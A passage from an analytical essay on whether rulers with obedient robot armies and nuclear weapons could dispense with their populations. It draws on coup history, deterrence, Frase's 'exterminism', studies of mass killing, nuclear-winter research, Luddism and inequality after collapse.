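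France exploded the device on 25 April, as the coup was collapsing. Yves Rocard, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, later said that the team had ignored the usual weather precautions because it wanted to get rid of the bomb and make the rebels lose interest in the site (Cockpit DZ). But the rebels seemed unaware of the device's value or indifferent to it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), which describes Bruno Tertrais's research on the test. Tertrais thinks President de Gaulle also wanted a show of authority.

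A test device on a tower would not have helped the generals much, because they needed the army in Algeria to follow them. In a television and radio broadcast on 23 April, de Gaulle had ordered soldiers not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with the coup. The broadcast would not have affected a robot army that the generals controlled.

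### Moscow, August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea when members of his own government moved against him. At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres away, lost all their normal communications. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) reconstructs the events from the prosecutors' evidence. The KGB had cut the lines, but officers in Moscow were told the next morning that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The briefcase team erased the equipment's memory and flew with it to Moscow at 7.40 that evening.

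The defence minister was one of the plotters and had his own nuclear briefcase. Tsypkin also counts the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, as a supporter of the coup, although the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that this had not been established. But the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed and, according to well-informed sources, agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. Even without a president, the general staff could apparently still have retaliated against a foreign attack. Moiseyev later boasted that he had shut the politicians out and had complete control, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*.

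For about three days, control of the world's largest arsenal depended on which politicians a few officers were willing to obey. If machines that checked codes had taken the officers' place, the plotters might have gained control of it, because at one point they held all three briefcases, according to Sokolski and Tertrais.

The plotters who took Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase in August 1991 could not have used it to solve their main problem. A crowd had surrounded the Russian parliament, and a KGB special unit would not attack the building. Robots that obeyed orders to attack would have been far more useful to them. When President Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief took his briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Gorbachev's experience suggests otherwise, since he got the button back in August 1991 but had lost his country by Christmas.

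### Could an owner get one?

Orwell expected that only three or four countries could ever afford the bomb, and nine now have it. Several people alive today could pay for a program as expensive as the American or South African one. The American wartime project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion at today's prices, and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. South Africa built its six bombs for a few hundred million dollars, by its government's account.

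The main obstacle has been getting the material for a bomb, rather than money. The material comes from large, specialised plants that governments own or closely supervise, and international inspectors check nuclear sites in nearly every country without nuclear weapons. These controls are imperfect. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria ran secret programmes that outsiders discovered only between 1991 and 2007. A plant in Pennsylvania lost at least 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the 1960s, possibly to Israeli agents.

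But those four programmes belonged to governments with territory, police and diplomats to protect them, and none produced a bomb, although Libya had a warhead design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A private owner would have to hide a similar project from his own government as well as foreign ones. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had hundreds of millions of dollars and many recruits with science degrees, tried to acquire nuclear weapons in the early 1990s but made no real progress.

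One or two bombs would not protect him for long either. To deter a large state, he would need weapons that could survive a surprise attack and still reach their targets, and those are much more expensive. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that its new land-based missile program would cost about $141 billion, more than the cost of the entire force of 2.3 million patrol robots. Better AI might reduce these costs, but a company building such a force would give its government a strong reason to seize it.

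Taking over a state that already has an arsenal would be much easier. General Pervez Musharraf did this in Pakistan in October 1999, when he overthrew the elected prime minister seventeen months after the country's first nuclear tests. The army already had great influence over the weapons, so he had no hostile custodians to win over. An elected president who became a dictator would start in an even better position, with legal authority over the arsenal from his first day in office. For anyone else, the nuclear part of the argument depends on capturing a government first.

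### Rivals with bombs of their own

A ruler with a robot army would probably not be the only one with nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda give these estimates of nuclear warheads for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage.

| Country | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
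| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | few or none |
| Israel | 90 | few or none |
| North Korea | 60 | few or none |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Governments with nuclear weapons could deter a foreign ruler from invading them with robots. They could do much less for the people he already ruled, because his own nuclear weapons would deter an invasion to free them. The most likely result would be several regimes that could not conquer one another, rather than a single ruler of the world.

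Deterrence also assumes the ruler has something to lose. If he no longer needed his people, a threat to kill them might not worry him much. Mao told other communist leaders in 1957 that half of humanity might die in a nuclear war and socialism would still win. Rivals would have to threaten what the ruler did value, such as his factories, robots and own life. The United States moved in this direction in 1980, when President Carter approved a plan that put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders and their bunkers.

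This check would fail if one ruler could destroy everyone else's weapons before they were used. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads in separate places and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each warhead, the attacker would miss at least one nearly two times out of three.

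That calculation treats each warhead separately, but a single discovery could expose many at once. Britain and France rely on keeping at least one missile submarine hidden at sea, so AI that could reliably find submarines might remove most of either country's protection. A successful attack on a command system might stop a whole arsenal from firing. Missile defences could then intercept the few weapons that survived. President Trump's planned Golden Dome system would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI, and nobody knows how well it would work.

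An attacker would have to trust all these systems to work the first time he used them together, against opponents who had probably seen the danger coming. Those opponents could build more missiles, hide them better, or decide to launch as soon as they detected an attack, which would increase the risk of accidental war. China already seems to be preparing to launch on warning. If a ruler found a reliable way to disable his rivals' nuclear weapons, they would have only their own robots to stop his robot army.

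## Whether the poor would be killed or left to die

If a ruler had robots that never refused an order, missiles that kept foreign armies away and an economy that ran without workers, he could decide whether most of his people lived or died. The American writer Peter Frase thinks such rulers could end up choosing to kill their people. He called this future exterminism in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin.

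Frase assumes that machines can do all the work. He then asks whether there is enough energy and raw material for everyone to live well, and whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls it. The answers give four possible societies:

| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism | Socialism |
| Hierarchy | Rentism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, the owners charge everyone else licence fees for goods that machines could copy for almost nothing. Under exterminism, there isn't enough for everyone, so the rich can keep their standard of living only if most people have a much lower one.

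Frase argues that bosses and workers have always fought over their shares but also needed each other. Once the rich have robots, they no longer need the workers, but they still have reason to fear them. Frase expanded the essay into a book, *Four futures* (2016), and Szetela's review quotes him calling the poor in such a world "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

The rich could buy the poor off with welfare, but Frase expects every concession to lead to bigger demands, as he thinks happened in the welfare states of the last century. The rich could also protect themselves with walls and drones, but the poor might one day break in. Because he thinks neither would last, he fears the rich would eventually wage a "genocidal war" against the poor.

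He offers this as a simplified extreme, not a forecast, but he told Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe* that many readers found it the most plausible of the four. He also said that people might die of "malign neglect", through epidemics, climate disasters and wars over resources, without organised killing. In a later interview, Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he said exterminism had become more real, and that climate change and the efforts of the rich to escape it had moved faster than he expected.

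The word "exterminism" came from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it for the nuclear arms race in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980). He meant features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards "the extermination of multitudes", even if nobody intends a massacre. The journalist Ben Tarnoff took up Frase's version in a 2017 Guardian article, *Robots won’t just take our jobs*. He warned that without political change, such as a tax on robots, the results of automation would range "from bad to apocalyptic".

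### Killing, expulsion, neglect and support

Deliberate killing is the hardest course for a ruler to carry out, because he has to decide on it and his forces have to keep at it for months or years. If he stops halfway, the survivors will know he wants them dead and will have no reason not to fight him.

A ruler can expel people just by taking the land he wants and guarding it, as Britain did in the Chagos Islands. But the people he expels still need somewhere to live. In 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert, and Stanton's book review *Final Solutions* points out that this was a method of genocide rather than an alternative to it.

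Neglect takes the least effort, because the owners only have to stop supplying food, medicine and electricity. It would kill large numbers of people only if they couldn't provide for themselves. Villagers with land and tools could go on farming and trading, but a city of ten million would quickly run out of food.

Supporting the poor at a low level costs money every year. It also leaves the ruler with a large, fairly healthy population that might organise against him.

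In Smith's *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the Robot Lords live in guarded enclaves and shut the poor out of the farms and mines. They neglect the people outside but never attack them, and those people's only hope is that someone inside will notice a rare talent or want a "novelty slave". If the robots guarded only the compounds, the people outside could run an economy much like today's. Their fate would therefore depend far more on how much land the owners fenced off than on the walls around the owners' houses.

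Ireland suffered something similar between 1845 and 1852. About a million people died after blight destroyed the potato crop, although the richest state in the world governed Ireland. The country kept exporting food, sometimes under armed escort. Landlords evicted hundreds of thousands of people, partly because cattle had become more profitable than tenants. The British government spent less than £10 million on relief, and a few years later it spent about £70 million on the Crimean War. Most historians do not think the government meant to kill anyone.

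The economist Amartya Sen has observed that famines do not happen in working democracies with a free press, because governments there have to win elections. A ruler with a robot army would not have to answer to anyone, so neglect could go on much longer.

### How often killers refuse

Mass killings have claimed between 80 and 200 million lives since 1900, according to Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, while 34 million soldiers died in the battles of the twentieth century. People did all this without robots, so human soldiers' refusal to carry out massacres has protected people less than the argument about robots implies.

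In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of fewer than 500 men. They were mostly working-class men from Hamburg whom the army considered too old for the front. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a town in Poland, set aside the men who could work, and shoot everyone else. Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. By nightfall the others had shot some 1,500 people.

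Browning used the interrogations of 210 former members to study the battalion. He found that over sixteen months it took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the gas chambers at Treblinka, about 166 victims for each man in the battalion.

Browning estimates that 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. Fear of punishment does not explain why the rest did, because in hundreds of trials after the war, no defence lawyer could document a case of anyone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. If 20 per cent refused, a commander who wanted 400 killers could easily make up for it by starting with 500 men.

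The first massacre, at Józefów, shook the policemen badly. In the largest shootings after that, their superiors brought in other units to do most of the killing, while the policemen surrounded the towns and forced people onto the trains. Browning found that they felt little responsibility for these deaths, which mostly happened out of their sight. So the men's reluctance changed who did the killing but didn't save the victims. Robots would take this division of labour further by doing the killing in place of other units.

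Mass killing also needs few people compared with the size of a country. Valentino (2001) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Final solutions*, that it usually starts with a small group of leaders and often goes ahead without the public's active support. He counts a campaign as mass killing if it causes at least 50,000 deaths within five years.

The political scientist John Mueller calculated that in Rwanda in 1994, 50,000 committed killers, about 2 per cent of Hutu men and boys over 13, could have killed some 700,000 people in a hundred days if each killed one person a week. Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted killers, later estimated that there were 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, still only about 3 per cent of the population.

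Leader Maynard thinks mass killing generally needs large parts of society to support it or at least acquiesce. But people can acquiesce by doing nothing, and he agrees that only a small minority of killers acted under threat of death.

If refusal has done so little to prevent killing, robots would add less to the danger than the argument implies. Leipzig is hard to reconcile with this, because a few thousand armed men there let a crowd go by. But the militiamen in Leipzig faced their own neighbours, in a crowd that looked as if it might win, while the policemen at Józefów faced foreigners whom their government had called enemies for years and who would never be able to hold them to account.

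The poor in Frase's scenario would be most of the population, including the soldiers' own parents. No modern government has killed most of its own people. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia came closest. Between a fifth and a quarter of the population died in under four years, and the regime relied heavily on young villagers it had taught to hate city people. Robots would therefore greatly increase a ruler's power to kill a majority of the population, though they would add little to his power to kill a minority.

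### Delay, witnesses and leaks

Even when most people obey, some of them tell others what is happening. From 1939 the Nazi government secretly murdered disabled patients from German hospitals and asylums. Doctors, nurses, clerks and bus drivers knew something about it, and families began to receive death notices that made no sense. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, denounced the murders in a sermon. Hitler stopped the central programme within weeks, after it had killed about 70,000 people. Hospital staff later resumed the killing more quietly, by starvation and drugs.

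The leak gained some patients time but did not save most of them. A ruler with robots might not have to allow even that delay, because far fewer people would know and he could finish before the news spread. But he could not hide the disappearance of a city. Relatives would notice, foreign satellites would photograph it, and any technician with access to the files could see what the robots' cameras had recorded.

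### Why a ruler might kill

The same Nazi programme is the closest precedent for killing people because they were considered useless. Officials called the patients "useless eaters", and a statistician calculated that the first 70,000 murders would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. Saving money was one motive, but Nazi doctors also believed the patients endangered the health of the German race.

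Frase relies more on fear of revolt. One difficulty is that robots good enough to kill a whole population would also be good enough to make a revolt almost hopeless, so the ruler would have little to fear. But a small risk adds up. If the poor had a 0.1 per cent chance of overthrowing him or his successors each year, the chance over a century would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10 per cent. Killing them would be risky too, because it might start the revolt he feared, or frighten his own allies into removing him. If the attempt had a 5 per cent chance of bringing him down, he would need to guard the poor for about 51 years before the yearly risk added up to as much. A ruler who thought only of his own lifetime would usually be safer leaving them alive. One who expected to found a dynasty, or to live for centuries, might decide otherwise.

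A ruler might also fear a single person with a deadly virus more than any crowd, and doubt that his surveillance would catch that person in time.

Scholars disagree about how far leaders reason in this way. Valentino sees mass killing as a brutal way to deal with serious threats, and thinks leaders have often turned to it after deportation or emigration failed. On that view, a ruler whose robots had already removed the threat would have little reason to kill. Stanton replies that Valentino underrates hatred. Germany's Jews were a threat only in Hitler's imagination, and in 1994 the Hutu extremists did not let Tutsis escape. If Stanton is right, a ruler who faced no threat might still kill people he hated.

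Leader Maynard offers a third explanation. He thinks leaders who order mass killings mostly take familiar ideas about war, crime and national security to an extreme. They persuade themselves that civilians are dangerous and guilty, that killing them is a duty, and that there is no alternative. The threat is almost always far smaller than they believe, and the killing often makes things worse for the leaders. In Guatemala, for example, the army's massacres drove many Maya villagers to join the guerrillas.

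A ruler who spent years watching a hungry crowd through his robots' cameras could easily come to see every person in it as a future attacker. This is the best reason to doubt that he would carefully weigh a 5 per cent risk against a 10 per cent one. But "the poor" are a much vaguer target than a nation or a religion, and the governments that killed people for their class in the last century mostly killed landlords and better-off peasants, in the name of the poor.

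### Why a ruler might not

Supporting the poor would be cheap in a much larger economy, and a fixed ration would take a smaller share of income as the economy grew. Fighting them would risk the ruler's factories and perhaps his life. Both sides would therefore gain from a settlement in which the poor stayed peaceful and the ruler kept them fed.

Neither side could hold the other to a settlement. The poor can't promise that their grandchildren will stay peaceful, and nobody could punish the ruler for breaking his word. Still, he would have reason to try the settlement first, because he couldn't undo a massacre if he changed his mind. He would give up little by waiting, since he could watch for signs of revolt and attack later if he saw any.

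Moral feeling would probably do more to prevent killing than it does to raise money for the poor. Plenty of people who never give to charity would be horrified by an order to kill poor people. The owners would also have cousins, old friends and former teachers among the poor. Some would want other people around for selfish reasons. Frase himself argues that the rich value power over others as well as goods, and that they might hire servants as a sign of status even when machines could do the work.

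The rich would also disagree among themselves. With the poor gone, the least wealthy owners would be at the bottom, and they might wonder who would be next. But disagreement protects people only where one ruler can stop another. Suppose there were 20 rulers, each with a separate territory and a 1 per cent chance of ordering a mass killing. The chance that at least one would do it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

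or about 18 per cent. If all 20 had to agree, the chance would be practically zero, provided they made up their minds independently. Human armies have given at least a few generals and ministers the chance to object. A ruler who commanded his robots alone would have removed even them.

Foreign governments have often failed to stop even weak states from killing people. Stanton thinks the Rwandan genocide might not have happened if about 5,500 heavily armed troops had been there with firm authority to act, but the United Nations withdrew instead. It would be unwise to expect foreign governments to act more bravely against a ruler with nuclear weapons.

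### What the owners might run short of

If nothing is scarce, Frase's argument leads to rentism, in which the poor pay fees and stay alive. So it matters whether an automated economy would be short of anything the poor use. They would use few of its chips or robots, but they would need land, energy and water.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so meeting all of that demand would take 2 million square kilometres. Deserts and other barren land, not counting ice, cover about 28 million square kilometres. They could therefore supply 14 times as much energy as the world uses today without using any farmland.

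An economy 30 times larger might need more than that. If its energy use grew in proportion, it would need 60 million square kilometres of solar farms, which would cover all the barren land and 32 million square kilometres of farmland and pasture, two-thirds of the present total. About 16 million square kilometres of farmland would be left. That would still be enough to feed everyone alive today if nobody ate animal products, since the crops would need only about 10 million. But one more year of growth at 10 per cent would reduce the remaining farmland to that 10 million, and any solar farms built after that would take land needed to feed people.

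Energy use would probably grow more slowly than output. The United States uses less than half as much energy per dollar of output as it did in 1975. Owners could also build nuclear power stations, or put solar panels at sea or in space. This kind of scarcity is a long way off unless growth becomes extremely fast, and it would result from how much the machines use rather than from the number of poor people.

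The fate of the poor would also depend on whether the owners were rivals. A few thousand people can't eat a continent's harvest, so a single secure ruler could decide that his economy was big enough. Rival rulers would find it much harder to stop expanding, because whoever first stopped building power stations and robot factories might lose the next war.

A ruler who wanted more land would still not need to kill everyone on it. He could move them to worse land and feed them there, which would cost him little at first. The danger to them would grow as he took more land, because each move would leave them more crowded and more dependent on his food deliveries, until he could starve them by stopping the deliveries.

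## Whether the outcome could be a return to life without modern technology

A ruler who could starve people by stopping food deliveries could also cut them off from electricity, medicine and spare parts. A war or a revolt might cut him off from these too. On a large enough scale, any of these events could return people to life without modern technology. Most people who consider this outcome dread it, but a few hope for it because they think people without machines would at least be free or equal again.

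Rulers with robot armies and nuclear weapons could wreck one another's industry in a war. Rebels could destroy the machines and the power stations and factories that keep them running. Or a ruling group could keep modern technology for itself and deny it to everyone else. Scientists have studied the effects of nuclear war for decades, and revolt against technology has at least one notorious advocate. Nobody seems to have made a full case for the possibility that rulers would deny others technology, so the best case for it has to draw on other arguments.

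### Soot and famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries that no bomb hits. If burning cities send soot above the clouds, rain can't wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, and it may then shade the ground for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would run out of food:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
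|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The estimates use the world's 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so the largest war would starve four people in five.

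Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and that farmers would not switch crops. Jehn (2026) reports in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that researchers who assume continued trade and rapid adaptation think people could prevent many, perhaps all, of these deaths. But that would take a lot of cooperation, and rulers who had just fought a nuclear war and didn't need most of their people would be unlikely to organise it.

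The largest war in the table uses more warheads than the 4,012 that all countries had deployed in January 2026. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) uses 2,000 warheads for its large war and describes countries as more likely to fire about half their arsenals than all of them.

The main dispute is about how high the soot would rise. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs. The simulated fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead started with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same climate effects as earlier researchers, so the two sides disagree mostly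 about the fires.

Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that the climate effects depend on how much there is to burn. They found no global effect with 10 kilograms of burning fuel per square metre. With 160 kilograms and a hundred such fires at once, soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. Nobody knows how well modern cities would burn. Jehn says estimates of the likelihood of nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed.

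Reisner and Wagman both worked at laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that these laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, but says that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily get the data and code behind Reisner's result. On the other side, Xia and the climate scientist Alan Robock accept that fire spread and smoke height are major uncertainties, according to the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*.

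The National Academies did not settle the dispute and gave no estimate of deaths. A United Nations panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. For now, the figure of 5 billion deaths is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, but it should not be dismissed as a scare story.

Bombed countries could lose modern technology even without a nuclear winter. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) warned that failures would spread through global supply chains. Jehn cites work suggesting that shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut farm output by up to 70 per cent. Rulers with robot armies would have even more reason than today's governments to bomb factories and power stations, because their enemies' armies would depend on these facilities.

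Still, some countries would probably survive. In Xia's model, Australia could feed itself even after the largest war, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both have power stations, mines and universities. They would run short of imported chips and medicines, but life there would still be far from medieval.

### Breaking the machines

From 1811, Luddite textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms, but they did not want a world without machines. Many of them earned their living on machines. In Nottinghamshire they often smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy stockings, and left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made frame-breaking a capital crime. It hanged 17 men at York in January 1813,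 and manufacturers kept buying machines.

Britain's food supply did not depend on the knitting frames that the Luddites broke in the 1810s. About a third of British workers farmed then, mostly with horses and hand tools. Today roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and cities need electric pumps for their water. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that food, water and power systems are so closely linked that a failure in one can bring down the others. After Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, some homes had no power for eleven months. Researchers estimated that the storm and its aftermath killed nearly 3,000 people, even though the rest of the United States was intact and could send help.

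In a fully automated economy, rebels who destroyed the machines would be destroying their own food supply, and the ruler would go hungry last. Suppose he wanted to feed his 455,000 supervisors and mechanics and their families, about 2 million people in all, for a year. A person can survive on roughly 225 kilograms of grain a year, so he would need

2,000,000 × 225 kg = 450,000 tonnes

At $250 a tonne, that would cost about $112 million, the price of 2,250 of his patrol robots. The rebels would need far more food for the rest of the population, and they could hardly hide it from him.

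Sensible rebels would try to capture the power stations rather than destroy them. In Petrograd in 1917, the Bolsheviks seized the telephone exchange, the railway stations and the electricity supply. A revolt seems more likely to cause a return to life without modern technology by accident than on purpose. If police robots and harvesting robots run the same software, a hack that stops the police robots could stop the harvest too.

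The best-known advocate of deliberately returning to life without modern technology was Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) reconstructs and rejects his argument. Kaczynski expected intelligent machines to leave humans either dead or living like domestic animals, perhaps with a small elite as the exception, which is close to what Smith fears. He wanted to destroy the factories, burn the technical books and keep nothing more advanced than water wheels and blacksmiths' work. He admitted that this would cause great suffering.

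Moen objects that Kaczynski counts only the harm technology does. Kaczynski says people can accept disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, while technology's problems are imposed on them. Moen replies that this difference might matter for assigning blame, but Kaczynski is comparing how well people live. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, and Kaczynski gives this almost no weight.

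Kaczynski also argued that groups that limit their technology lose to groups that don't. If he was right, a country that destroyed its machines would be at the mercy of any neighbour that kept its robots. He hoped that a revolution in the United States would disrupt the world economy badly enough for others to follow, but the industrial system would have to collapse in every country that had one. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people gets rid of every machine less than 271 years old after a civil war that kills half the population, but they live behind a mountain range that outsiders hardly ever cross.

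### Keeping technology from everyone else

A ruler might deny people technology because skilled people with good tools are dangerous to him. A workshop that repairs farm drones can also build attack drones, and someone with a biology laboratory might make a virus. If he no longer needed anyone's work, he would lose little by closing both, and robots could search for any that reopened. Owners might also deprive people of technology without planning to. If their robots guarded every mine and power station, as in Smith's essay, the people outside would soon run out of parts.

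The usual precedent for giving up a technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, though they only limited who could make guns and never got rid of them. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin wrote that the country then went back to the sword for more than two centuries, but historians have since corrected much of his account. David Howell found that farmers kept a great many guns to drive off wild boar, and that in some areas villagers had more guns than the samurai did. Guns mattered less mainly because Japan was at peace. The greater threat to the shoguns came from abroad, when American warships arrived in 1853 with much better weapons, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years.

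Governments have found it even harder to suppress knowledge. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to set up the country's first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, yet perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of them could read by 1860.

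A future ruler could deny people modern technology by controlling the supply of parts, without banning any books. A textbook isn't enough to make an advanced chip, because the work takes machines that only a few companies know how to build. But people without chips could still make bicycles, steam engines, simple radios and penicillin. Unless the robots also destroyed ordinary workshops, life would be closer to that of 1930 than that of 1400.

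Denying people modern technology would also make them harder for a ruler to watch. His surveillance depends on their phones, bank cards and cameras, and a farmer who owns none of these leaves few traces. North Korea's government keeps nearly everybody off the internet, but it lets millions of people have mobile phones, with software that takes screenshots for officials to check. A ruler with a robot army would probably also hand out devices that he controlled, which would be oppressive but not a return to life without modern technology.

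### Would people rebuild?

Even the largest war in Xia's estimates would leave plenty of people. Of 6.7 billion, about 5.3 billion would have no food and bombs would kill nearly 0.4 billion, so

6.7 − 5.3 − 0.4 = 1.0 billion

That is roughly the world's population in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising. The survivors would also know much that nobody knew in 1800, such as that germs cause disease and how to make a generator. They would have millions of books, and more salvageable steel and copper than they could use. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), think humanity would probably recover from even a very severe collapse.

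Skills can disappear faster than books. After Roman rule in Britain ended around 410, potters there stopped using the wheel for more than two centuries. Greece lost writing after about 1200 BC and did not regain it for some 400 years. In both places the lost skill returned from abroad, where people had never stopped using it. This is a good reason to expect that a loss of modern technology would be shorter if a few countries kept it than if none did.

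Fuel is a more serious worry, because miners have already taken much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. The world still has around a trillion tonnes of coal that companies could mine profitably today. If people with simple tools could reach only 1 per cent of it, they would have 10 billion tonnes. Britain mined about 15 million tonnes a year in 1800, and at that rate the coal would last more than 600 years. At Britain's 1913 rate of nearly 290 million tonnes, it would last about 35. So there would probably be enough to start again, but people would have to use it carefully. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation called *The Knowledge* (2014), thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult. Survivors could use charcoal and water power instead, but both would limit how fast industry grew.

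War and revolt therefore look unlikely to end industrial technology for good, though recovery could take generations. Kaczynski worried that people would get the factories running again within a few years. If a ruling few kept technology from everyone else, the loss could last much longer, because they would be working to prevent recovery. But they would need advanced machines to do this, so humanity as a whole would not have lost the technology.

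### Would people be more equal?

The economists Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson worked out how unequal a society can be without letting anyone starve. Suppose everyone outside a small elite gets just enough to live on, and the elite takes the rest. The Gini coefficient is then

G* = ((α−1)/α)(1−ε)

where α is average income divided by the income a person needs to survive, and ε is the elite's share of the population. If average income is twice subsistence, α is 2. With a tiny elite, ε is almost zero, so

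G* ≈ (1/2) × 1 = 0.5

If α is 20, the maximum is 0.95. A reset would therefore lower the limit on inequality, but only because an elite would have less to take. At 0.5, the elite still has half of all income, and everyone else has so little that one bad harvest could starve them.

Milanovic and colleagues then compared this limit with estimates for real societies before industry. They set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices.

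| Society | α | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 75% |
| England, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 57% |
| India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 113% |
| Mexico, 1790 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 105% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 55% |

Most of these societies were about as unequal as the United States is now, at 0.42, although they were far poorer. Their elites typically took around three-quarters of what they could have taken. Figures above 100 per cent mean either that some people lived on less than $300 or that the estimates are wrong. Errors are quite possible, because the estimates rest on rough lists of social classes and their incomes. China's low figure suggests that poor farming societies did not have to be very unequal, but China was unusual.

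People who live by hunting and gathering tend to share more equally. But the world probably had no more than 10 million people before farming began, or about one for every 800 alive today, so we couldn't reach equality by returning to that way of life without almost everyone dying.

The historian Walter Scheidel makes the best case that catastrophe brings equality. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argues that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues. In the century after the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, English labourers' real wages roughly doubled. Scheidel thinks all-out nuclear war might make incomes more equal today, but he cautions readers about wishing for greater equality.

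The Black Death raised wages because it left landlords short of workers while the fields and animals remained intact. A nuclear winter would ruin the fields as well. A ruler who still had working robots would not need the survivors' labor, so they would have nothing to bargain with. Even plague has not always made societies more equal. An outbreak around 1630 killed perhaps a third of northern Italy's people, but the economic historian Guido Alfani found that inequality there hardly changed.

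Where catastrophes did level incomes, the effect was often temporary. Alfani found that inequality in Italy started rising again about a century after the Black Death. The collapse of Roman government ruined many of the richest families in western Europe, but local strongmen soon began offering farmers protection in return for crops and labour. Their successors were armoured nobles like the one Smith's farmer shoots in 1400.
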